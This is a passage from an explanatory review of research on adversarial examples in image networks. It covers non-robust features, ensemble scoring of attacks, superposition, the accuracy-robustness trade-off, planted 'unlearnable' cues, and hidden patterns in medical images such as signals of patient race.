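Li and colleagues used the recipe of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild two collections of photographs from the internal features of a standard network and of an adversarially trained one. They trained networks on the rebuilt pictures with each of four training methods, fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and measured its accuracy on test photographs. A feature's relative usefulness is that accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original photographs. Their main measure is the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods.

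| Pictures and training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst of the four methods | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, worst of the four methods | 0.672 | 0.134 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, training on labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |

Non-robust features that the researchers extracted from the label-free networks also carried over poorly to other training methods. Likewise, attacks transferred well between networks of three designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

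Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that a network associates it with a label. That comparison goes too far, because the faint patterns in CIFAR-10 let networks classify unaltered photographs, while a planted pattern predicts the label only in data that someone has tampered with.

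The low scores may also have a simpler cause. Pictures rebuilt from a standard network still look mostly like the unrelated photographs they started from. A network trained to fill in missing patches reduces its error most by learning that visible content, and it never receives a label that would reward encoding the faint pattern. The linear classifier can then recover little of the pattern from the network's features, however informative the pattern is.

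So if a pattern is useful under one training method, it does predict the label, but other learners may not acquire it. For questions about learned goals, whether a learner acquires the pattern matters more than whether the pattern is predictive.

### Sorting attacks with an ensemble

Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the four networks' outputs. They then measured how much an attack on the original network changed this average:

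score = JS( F(x), F(x_adv) ) / ρ

F is the averaged output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The divisor ρ is the typical distance between ordinary pictures of the two classes. If an attack makes the original network label a dog as a cat, a score of 1 means the output of the four other networks changes as much as it would between a real dog and a real cat. A score near 0 means their output barely changes, so the attack has exploited a flaw in the original network. Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs".

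The next table shows what share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks scored below 0.10. Sharpness-aware training, in the middle column, searches for weights that keep the loss low even when they shift slightly.

| Largest change to each number | Standard training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
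| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | | | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | | | 3.5% |

When the perturbation limit is tiny, PGD attacks on a standard network succeed much less often, and most of the successful ones exploit flaws specific to that network. At a limit of 8/255, almost all successful PGD attacks alter something that the other networks also respond to. The network-specific flaws still exist at that limit, since Nakkiran's attack, which exploits them, fooled its target 98.6% of the time, but PGD rarely uses them.

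Crawford and colleagues also measured the smallest change that alters the shared features. It averaged about 3/255 for standard and sharpness-aware training, and about 13/255 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training therefore removes flaws but leaves the faint features as fragile as before, while adversarial training makes both kinds of attack harder.

In another test, the researchers applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour shifts to pictures they had already attacked. After an ordinary attack, the network still gave the attacker's label for 95.1% of the pictures. After an attack of Nakkiran's kind, it went back to the correct label for 85.7% of them. The network had seen such alterations throughout training, so a pattern that survives them is more likely to have helped it classify real photographs.

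The measure assumes that networks with different random starts learn nearly the same thing. Crawford and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for some designs and datasets. They also think that flaws and features lie on a spectrum, so any cutoff, including 0.10, is somewhat arbitrary. Because the four extra networks share the original's design, training data and training method, a flaw common to all such networks would look like a feature of the data.

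### What survives in "robust" pictures

Crawford and colleagues used the same score to work out why training a network on pictures rebuilt from an adversarially trained network gives so little protection against strong attacks. With perturbations limited to 8/255, only 9.6% of successful attacks on a network trained this way scored below 0.10, which suggests that most of them exploited non-robust features rather than flaws.

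They rebuilt the photographs a second time, using the features of the network trained on the rebuilt pictures. The new pictures mostly looked like the random photographs used as starting points, as happens with a standard network. Li and colleagues found a similar lack of protection using different attacks. With perturbations limited to 4/255, networks trained on rebuilt pictures kept 3.52% accuracy when they learned from labels and 0.23% when they used contrastive learning.

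One possible reason is that a robust feature can be made of many non-robust ones. A network can recognise a dog by its whole head or by a small part, such as its nose. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features are small pieces of visible patterns. They trained networks on fixed-target pictures, where only non-robust features point to the right class, and tested them on pictures rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have scored below chance. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, they scored 21.8% to 24.4%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, they scored only 11.1% to 14.3%.

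This evidence depends on the test pictures containing no separate non-robust features, and later results from Crawford and colleagues cast doubt on that. The above-chance scores could come from pieces of visible patterns or from faint patterns that the rebuilding failed to remove. If Springer and colleagues are right, some "invisible" features are less alien than they seem, because a person could see the nose once someone pointed it out. But they still could not see the small change that makes a network respond as if the nose were different.

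### Superposition as a cause

A different explanation starts inside the network. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their answers, often describe a network as representing each concept by a direction in its internal activity. A network with 20 internal units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 concepts, some of the directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The strength that the network reads for concept j is then

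a_j + Σ a_i · (v_j · v_i), summed over every other concept i

where a_i is how strongly concept i is present and v_j · v_i is the overlap between the two directions. On ordinary inputs few concepts are present at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can make it large. Suppose that 50 other concepts each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker can raise each concept by 0.05. Raising the target alone adds 0.05 to the reading. Raising the other 50 as well adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25 more, although none of them has anything to do with the target.

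*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this in small artificial networks and found that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The less often each feature appeared in the data, the more features the network packed in and the more vulnerable it generally became. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

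Their evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet measure superposition exactly in these networks or adjust it at will. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break internal activity down into a larger set of features, on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed activity more accurately in adversarially trained versions of the network, which is consistent with less superposition. PGD attacks raised the number of active features near the end of the network from about 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by combining many features.

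Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a task in which the correct answer is always known. Each class has its own inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing which total is largest. None of 1,000 attempts succeeded when the network had one internal unit per class. Attacks did succeed when it had fewer units than classes, and the perturbations PGD found closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps.

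The same experiments weaken the link between transfer and predictive features. The researchers varied which inputs tended to appear together in the training data:

| Inputs in the training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 33% |
| Linked across all classes | 98% |

Stronger links made separately trained networks arrange their directions the same way, so the same attack worked on all of them. No faint extra pattern predicts the label in this task. Networks can therefore share a vulnerability because their training data gave them the same internal layout, and Crawford and colleagues' ensemble measure would count that vulnerability as a feature of the data.

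Superposition explains the relabelling experiments less well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from altered pictures because they contain overlapping combinations of useful features. An attack raises the target class's own inputs a little, so this could explain some of the learning in the random-target version. But in the fixed-target version, the much stronger visible evidence points to the wrong class, and the new network still chose the right class nearly half the time. Repeating that version in a toy network would show whether interference alone can produce the result.

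Overlap also explains less in networks with enough units to represent the classes separately. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, another type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and compared the overlap between class directions with how each attack affected other classes. With only two units before the final layer, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified just 58.7% of ordinary photographs correctly. With ten units, one per class, it classified 89.3% correctly and the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-unit network, so something else must explain most of their structure, possibly overlap in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

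### Are networks as tangled as the theory assumes?

Late in 2026, several studies questioned how much superposition real networks contain. The idea became popular partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Gorton and Lewis did their study. Preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, which treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, suggested that about 90% of these halves have one main job. Cammarata also retrained an older image network with an improved design but the same size and data, and found 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret.

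In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached a compatible result by examining what neurons add to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The same neuron may still serve different purposes at different times. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel.

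Superposition is less likely to be the main cause of adversarial examples if networks rarely pack unrelated concepts together, but neurons that are easy to interpret don't rule out interference. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Those activations barely matter on ordinary text, but interference attacks make many weak effects add up, which ordinary text rarely does. The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests of 23 models, in which larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total.

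Some overlap is also unavoidable, no matter how clear the neurons are. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses among more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) using an internal state of 4,096 numbers, so the directions for different tokens cannot all be at right angles. None of the late-2026 results measures resistance to attack. Attacking Cammarata's retrained image network would be a more direct test. If it is as easy to fool as the original, tangled neurons were probably not the main cause of the original's vulnerability.

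### Which perturbations add to the consistent set

When a faint pattern predicts the label, the consistent set includes a rule that uses it, like "follow the pattern" in the earlier cat example. Any learner that can detect the pattern can adopt that rule.

Other perturbations exploit a flaw in the network instead of a real feature. Suppose a network answers "cat" whenever an attacker adds some faint pattern, but the pattern is no more common in ordinary pictures of cats than in other pictures. A rule based on the pattern would do no better than guessing on the training pictures, so training would rule it out. The flawed network still fits the training data, and in that sense it belongs to the consistent set. But it gives its odd answers only on inputs that rarely occur among ordinary pictures, and another network will probably give them on different inputs, so such flaws don't give learners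 in general a rival criterion to acquire.

The two problems also need different checks and fixes. Developers can find many flaws by training several networks and looking for disagreement, or by slightly rotating and cropping the input, and they can reduce flaws with sharpness-aware training. These methods have little effect on a faint pattern that predicts the label. To address such a pattern, developers would need to change the data or the training objective, or find out what the pattern is.

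A developer can't tell from transfer alone which problem they have, because networks can share a layout without sharing a predictive feature. Stronger evidence comes from training a new network on the altered pictures and finding that it classifies untouched ones correctly. The faint patterns in CIFAR-10 pass both tests for networks that learn from labels, so they enlarge the consistent set for a wide range of such networks. Li and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the patterns do this for every learner, and some signals between language models work only when the models are closely related. To find out whether a pattern adds to a learner's consistent set, a developer therefore has to test learners of that kind.

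## Why a learner adopts a cue people cannot see

When a faint pattern predicts the label, following it is only one of many rules that fit the training data. Training can favour that rule because the pattern predicts the label more accurately than anything visible does, or because it is no more accurate but easier to learn. Simple mathematical models show how accuracy alone can be enough, and experiments in which researchers plant a cue in the training pictures show the effect of ease of learning.

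### Ten thousand weak cues and one visible one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

each of x₂, …, x_(d+1) = η·y + random noise with a standard deviation of 1

The strong feature represents something visible, such as a cat shape, and the weak ones represent faint pixel patterns. Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. The mean of each weak feature is shifted towards the label by only 0.03 standard deviations, so its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

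The weak inputs do much better when added together. For an example of class +1, their sum averages 10,000 × 0.03 = 300, with a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The sum therefore averages three standard deviations above zero, and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. The most accurate rule possible combines the sum with the visible feature and is right 99.95% of the time, but the visible feature determines the answer in only about 0.6% of cases, when the sum is close to zero.

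An attacker who can shift every input by 0.06 can turn each weak input's average from +0.03 to −0.03. The sum then averages −300 and is wrong 99.87% of the time. The same shift moves the visible feature from 1 to 0.94, so it stays positive.

A learner that minimises error will rely on the sum, because using only the visible feature would make it wrong on 5% of examples. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in real images of handwritten digits. A linear classifier with standard training put weight even on weakly predictive pixels, while an adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain predictive strength. Standard training on only the more predictive pixels produced a robust classifier. Adding less predictive pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

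### The limit on having both

In this model, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on at most a fraction δ of ordinary examples, and the attacker may shift each input by at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can correctly classify at most 19% of attacked examples, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can correctly classify at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the visible feature achieves both.

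The factor of 19 comes from two groups of examples that no classifier can tell apart. When an attacker reverses the weak inputs of a class +1 example whose visible feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an ordinary class −1 example whose visible feature is wrong. Answering "+1" is right for the attacked example and wrong for the ordinary one. The first group makes up 95% of class +1 and the second makes up 5% of class −1, so a classifier can gain at most 19 percentage points of accuracy under attack for each point of ordinary accuracy it loses.

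A companion theorem shows that when the weak inputs are slightly stronger (η of at least 4/√d), training a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, gives over 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs but under 1% under attack. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier with 95% accuracy in both cases.

The bound depends on the visible feature being imperfect. If p were 1, the bound would disappear and a perfectly accurate classifier could also be robust, but standard training might still not find it. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and at least one is also perfectly robust, but standard training produces an accurate, fragile one. So a learner will not necessarily use a reliable visible cue.

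### Two ways of measuring distance

The attacker in the Tsipras model succeeds because a shift that is tiny on the scale of the visible feature is large compared with the gap between the classes. Ilyas and colleagues make this comparison exact for data in which each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud:

x ~ N( y·μ, Σ )

Here μ is the average of class +1, −μ is the average of class −1, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the data vary in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ and classifies x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions where the data vary little, because a small difference there is more informative.

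The ordinary distance ‖δ‖, which treats all directions equally, crudely represents how different two images look to a person. A second distance, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), measures a change in units of the data's natural variation in that direction. A non-robust feature corresponds to a direction in which a change is small by the first measure and large by the second.

Suppose the data have a broad direction with variance 1 and class averages at ±1, and a fine direction with variance 0.01 and class averages at ±0.1. The two directions are equally useful, since in each the averages lie one standard deviation from zero. But a step of 0.2 covers the whole gap between the averages in the fine direction and only a tenth of the gap in the broad direction.

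Ilyas and colleagues prove that an attacker who pays a penalty C for distance raises the learner's loss by

Σᵢ [ ( C·sᵢ / (C·sᵢ − 1) )² − 1 ]

where sᵢ is the variance in direction i. With C = 200, the fine direction contributes 3 to this sum and the broad one about 0.01. If the same total variance were spread evenly over both directions, the sum would be only 0.04. In general, for a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction, so that the data's distance and the ordinary one agree up to scale.

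Adversarial training leaves the estimated averages alone but makes the learner behave as if the data varied more than they do. For attacks below a certain strength, a true variance s becomes

s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

where λ depends on the strength of the attack. Taking 1/λ = 0.1 as an illustration gives these weights in the example:

| Direction | True variance | Weight, standard training | Variance after adversarial training | Weight, adversarial training |
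|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 | 1 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 10 | 0.137 | 0.73 |

The weight on the fine direction falls from ten times that on the broad one to slightly less than it. Ilyas and colleagues therefore view adversarial training as a way to impose a prior for features that are consistent with ordinary distance. This prior is a preference that comes from people, not from the data.

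Two gaps separate this result from human vision. The formula does not contain μ, so it measures how unlikely attacked images look for their class, not how often the classifier gets them wrong. Ordinary distance is also a poor measure of what people notice.

Results about simple classifiers may also not carry over to neural networks. In *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, Hayes (2020) trained a linear classifier on data with class averages at ±1 and let the attacker shift each training input by 20, which in effect mislabels almost everything. The classifier still reached 84.06% accuracy, where the best possible was 84.13%. Neural networks on CIFAR-10 did not show this behaviour. Hayes says the result does not contradict the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but it is a good reason to treat both models as showing what can happen and to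 use experiments to find out whether it does.

### Planting a cue in the training pictures

Natural photographs make poor test cases because nobody knows exactly which faint patterns they contain. Privacy researchers accidentally created a better test case while trying to let people post photographs that would be useless for training a network. They looked for invisible noise that a network would learn instead of the picture.

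In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) made such noise by running PGD in reverse, so that each step lowered the loss for the correct label and made the picture easier to classify. They alternated between training a network for a few steps and adjusting the noise, until the network made almost no errors. No pixel value changed by more than 8/255, and every label stayed correct. In one version each picture had its own noise, and in another all pictures of a class shared it.

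Later versions used much simpler cues. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) changed a single pixel in each picture. All pictures of a class got the same extreme colour in the same position, chosen to differ as much and as consistently as possible from the original photographs. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, January 2026) made noise using only a linear classifier. This took about 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about 27 minutes for Huang and colleagues' method.

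The table shows how a ResNet-18 trained on each set classified untouched CIFAR-10 test photographs, where guessing would score 10%.

| Planted cue | Trained without the cue | Trained with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, noise for each picture | 94.77% | 19.93% |
| Huang and colleagues, noise for each class | 94.95% | 16.42% |
| Wu and colleagues, one pixel | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| Liu and colleagues, noise from a linear classifier | 92.11% | 12.77% |

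The altered training pictures still had visible content to learn from. When Wu and colleagues gave them to a network trained on ordinary photographs, it correctly labelled 94.00% of those with error-minimising noise and 99.52% of those with the changed pixel. "Follow the shape" and "follow the cue" therefore both fit the training data. Unlike in the relabelling experiments, both also gave the true label, yet the networks trained on the altered pictures learned the cue.

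Larger networks did no better. Wu and colleagues trained networks with between 0.37 million and 146 million weights on the one-pixel data, and all scored between 14.7% and 21.8%. Two vision transformers scored about 18%. Huang and colleagues also added their noise to the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face-recognition training set. The resulting network recognised those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

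### Putting one class's noise on another class's picture

Low accuracy on clean photographs shows that a network did not learn to recognize the objects, but not what it learned instead. To find out, researchers add one class's noise to a picture of another class and check whether the network's answer matches the noise or the object.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) ran this test in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, using photographs the networks had never seen. If the cue determines the answer, a network should classify every photograph correctly when each carries its own class's cue, none when each carries the next class's cue, and a tenth when the cues are random.

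| Cue on the test photograph | One pixel | Autoregressive noise | Four tinted patches | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own class's | 86.33% | 100% | 99.99% | 93.17% |
| The next class's | 0.86% | 0% | 0.25% | 6.38% |
| A random class's | 12.41% | 10.40% | 10.42% | 14.88% |

In autoregressive noise, a class-specific formula computes each value from its neighbours. The blur also differs by class and is strong enough for people to see. In all four cases, the networks behaved almost exactly as they would if they used only the cue. Shown a photograph of a dog with the cat cue, they would nearly always fail to classify it as a dog.

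In the same kind of test, Liu and colleagues measured how often the network gave the label belonging to the noise. With noise from their linear classifier, it did so for 96.36% of test photographs. Wu and colleagues got 72.43% for the single pixel but only 48.97% for error-minimising noise, perhaps because noise made for one picture partly depends on what is in that picture.

A developer might never notice that a learner relies on such a cue, because held-out data from the same source also contain it. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) found that networks trained on data with such a cue scored at least 99.98% on held-out pictures with the cue and between 10% and 15.3% on pictures without it.

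Including pictures without the cue in the training set helps. When Huang and colleagues added per-picture noise to 80% of the training set and left the rest clean, accuracy on clean photographs rose to 86.85%, because following the noise no longer fits every example. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30%, so the noisy pictures added little. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues found that 45,000 altered pictures improved a network less than 5,000 extra clean ones did. These results suggest that the network learns to classify a picture by its noise when there is some and by the object when there isn't. That rule fits the whole training set but would still misclassify a dog carrying the cat cue.

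### What the network still learns about the objects

A network's answers can depend on the cue even if its internal features also describe the object. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) looked for such features by freezing all but the last layer of a trained network. They retrained that layer on 5,000 clean photographs, a tenth of the original training set, and tested the network on clean photographs. If the frozen layers contained nothing useful, the network should score no better than the 35.97% they got from one with random weights.

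The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at each network's best stage of training, alongside the accuracy of networks trained adversarially on the same pictures.

| Planted cue | Standard training | Last layer retrained | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise, by class | 14.49% | 34.09% | 85.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, by picture | 24.56% | 39.56% | 85.64% |
| One pixel | 15.35% | 47.70% | 11.77% |
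| Autoregressive noise | 13.77% | 58.73% | 84.09% |
| Random noise, by class | 10.03% | 66.79% | 86.36% |
| Adversarial examples | 7.96% | 69.99% | 85.32% |

The highest score, for adversarial examples, is the least surprising because these examples carry faint patterns that do predict real classes, so the retrained layer only had to match those patterns with the right labels. Random and autoregressive noise contain no information about real objects, so the scores of 66.79% and 58.73% are better evidence that networks learn some visible content despite the cue. The retrained layer recovered nothing from networks trained with class-wise error-minimising noise.

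With random and autoregressive noise, the networks learned useful features in the first few passes through the data and then lost them as training went on. Huang and colleagues had also noticed that stopping early avoids the effect of random noise. But a developer would have little reason to stop, since accuracy on the training pictures keeps improving.

This evidence weakens the claim that an invisible cue prevents a network from learning anything else, but the cue still decides the network's answers. The network with random noise had features good enough for 66.79% accuracy at its best, but by the end of training it scored 10.03%, the same as guessing. To recover the useful features, the researchers needed 5,000 photographs they knew to be free of the cue, and a developer unaware of the cue could not pick out such photographs.

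### What adversarial training recovers

Adversarial training undoes most of these cues. In the experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, it reached 87.16% accuracy on ordinary photographs and came within about three points of that on five of the six altered sets in the table. An adversary that can change each number by 8/255 can erase or reverse noise of that size during training, so the noise stops predicting the label. Even an adversary limited to 2/255 restored accuracy to 78.15% against the noise of Liu and colleagues. However, Zhu and colleagues prove that if the planted noise may be more than four times as large as the adversary's changes, someone can design noise that survives adversarial training.

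The single pixel survives because its change exceeds the adversary's limits. According to Kim and Sandoval-Segura, it changes a pixel value by 0.68 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while error-minimising noise changes no value by more than 0.03. The single-pixel change is still smaller in Euclidean distance, at 1.07 against 1.49. A person could see the pixel, but would probably take it for a speck.

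Hiding parts of the picture helps against the pixel. Wu and colleagues raised accuracy from 15.56% to 61.68% by blanking out a random square of each training picture, and to 79.70% by also applying random distortions such as rotations and colour changes. Blanking out a square did little on its own against error-minimising noise, which covers the whole picture, and accuracy was only 25.83%. Each remedy works against cues of a certain form, so a developer has to guess the form in advance.

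Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require such a guess about size. They trained a linear classifier on the altered pictures, removed the directions it used from every picture, and trained a network on what remained. This raised accuracy to 87.94% for the single pixel and 89.98% for class-wise error-minimising noise. The remedy failed on autoregressive noise, where accuracy was 13.03%, because a linear classifier cannot find that cue.

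### The preference for simple features

The usual explanation for these results is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest of several features that fit the training data. The planted cues are simple because one weighted sum can detect a fixed pattern, without the many layers of computation needed to recognise a dog from any angle. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise by class to CIFAR-10, a linear classifier labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 training pictures correctly. A linear classifier's accuracy on the original pictures was only 46.53%.

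Once a network has learned an easy cue, training gives it little push to learn anything harder. With the usual loss function, each picture pushes the network towards the correct label in proportion to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network already assigns to that label. In a task with ten classes, q starts at about 0.1, so 1 − q is about 0.9. Once the cue has raised q to 0.999, 1 − q is only 0.001. The push is then about 900 times weaker, and the network learns little about the visible object.

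Wu and colleagues propose a related explanation, that gradient descent tends to stop at the solution nearest its starting point. Their network's weights moved much less in reaching 90% accuracy on the one-pixel training pictures than a network's weights did in reaching the same accuracy on ordinary ones.

Liu and colleagues propose that planted cues work by making the network behave more like a linear classifier. As evidence, they show that networks trained on partly altered data are more vulnerable to one-step gradient attacks, which work best on linear functions. When half the training pictures contained their noise, a change of 1/255 lowered the network's accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 for a network trained only on clean pictures. But a network that relies on faint patterns should be easy to attack whether or not it is linear, so this test does not distinguish between the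 two explanations.

Simplicity also fails to explain several of the results. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier could identify the class of autoregressive noise only 39.58% of the time, even with the photographs removed, compared with 53.88% for ordinary photographs. By that measure the noise is the more complicated cue, yet networks trained on photographs with the noise added scored 13.77% on clean ones. A two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise, so it may be simple for networks of that type. But if "simple" means whatever a network learns easily, the explanation is circular. The order of learning is also hard to explain this way, since networks exposed to random noise learned something about the objects before they came to rely on the supposedly easier cue.

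In the Tsipras model, the learner adopts a rule that adds up 10,000 weak inputs only because it makes fewer errors than a rule that uses one visible feature. Simplicity does not explain the choice, since the one-feature rule is at least as simple.

The preference also depends on the network's earlier training. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. After further training on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, it classified 61.82% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 84.10% when trained without the noise. As they replaced more of its pretrained layers with random ones, it relied more on the noise. The cue was the same throughout, so its simplicity cannot explain the difference. A network that already has features for recognising animals can use them to fit the labels with little additional learning.

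Wu and colleagues, by contrast, report that a network already trained on clean CIFAR-10 switched to using the pixel when they trained it further on the one-pixel pictures. This is hard to reconcile with their own account, because the network already had the nearest solution. The size of the training steps may matter, since their usual setting was 100 times that of Li, Xu and colleagues.

Unlike natural cues, planted cues are perfectly predictive and, in most cases, designed to be easy to learn. *SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making data unlearnable, points out that such shortcuts also occur naturally. The green backgrounds in many photographs of frogs are one example. The experiments show what a network does when its data contain such a cue, but not how often ordinary data contain one. A cue probably has to be stronger to override what a pretrained network has already learned, but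 this is possible. Li, Xu and colleagues designed noise specifically to override what a pretrained ResNet-18 had learned, and its accuracy on clean photographs fell to 14.40%.

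## Medical images: predictions from patterns radiologists do not see

Researchers designed most of the cues in the last section for a network to find. Medical images are a good place to look for cues that nobody planted, because radiologists can say which signs they look for, and hospitals often record who the patient was and which machine took the picture. Researchers can use this information to check what a network's answers depend on.

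### Relabelled scans and slides

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (April 2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on medical images. They used five datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The datasets contain tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound images. They chose the target classes at random and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255.

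New networks trained on the altered pictures reached 59.24% accuracy on untouched tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. They reached 81.62% at detecting pneumonia on untouched chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Both figures average the accuracy for each class, so common classes do not dominate. The networks also beat chance on the other three datasets, and still did when the researchers doubled the limit on the changes to the pictures.

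Visible cues can leak into random-target pictures, as Goh showed on CIFAR-10, and Mouton and colleagues did not measure this leakage. Their pneumonia result may be less open to this doubt. They describe the altered training set as looking mislabelled to a specialist. If every label was wrong, the labels "healthy" and "pneumonia" were swapped throughout, so a network that learned from visible signs would have scored below 50%.

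### Accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures

The researchers also trained networks adversarially. They tested each network on ordinary pictures, on the same pictures with blur, noise, contrast changes and other corruptions, and on pictures altered by a strong adversarial attack.

| Pictures and training method | Ordinary | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
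| Tissue slides, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

On tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12.47 points on ordinary pictures and raised it by 20.89 points on corrupted ones. The adversarially trained network would therefore make fewer errors overall than the normally trained one only if corruptions like these affected more than about 37% of the slides it received. For retinal scans, the break-even point is about 24%.

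Pneumonia X-rays were an exception. Adversarial training did not give the best accuracy on corrupted X-rays, and the network trained only on non-robust features still did well on them. This suggests that a feature may remain useful under ordinary blur or noise even if a change designed to fool the network can reverse it.

The pictures were only 32 by 32 pixels, and all the networks shared one design. The corruptions were artificial, and hospitals differ in ways that blur and noise do not imitate. The researchers did not train any network on corrupted pictures, though doing so might have narrowed the gap without adversarial training.

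The experiment also does not identify the patterns. A faint pattern could predict pneumonia because the disease causes it, because patients with pneumonia tend to differ in age from the others, or because staff tend to image them on a particular machine. Testing on pictures from the same source as the training pictures cannot show which explanation is correct.

### Recognising a patient's race

Some patterns that radiologists miss carry information about the patient. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they define as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists widely believe they cannot tell a patient's race from medical images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) supports this belief with a direct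 comparison, in which a chest X-ray model's internal features revealed significantly more about race and other characteristics than radiologists could tell.

Gichoya and colleagues measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random person outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

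| What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the dataset used in training | 0.97–0.99 |
| Chest X-rays from a different dataset | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The last three rows test obvious explanations, and none predicts nearly as well as the X-rays themselves. Networks also did well on X-rays that showed no disease, and on X-rays in which the researchers had dimmed the brightest areas to hide differences in bone density. However, a model trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group scored only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually makes it smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

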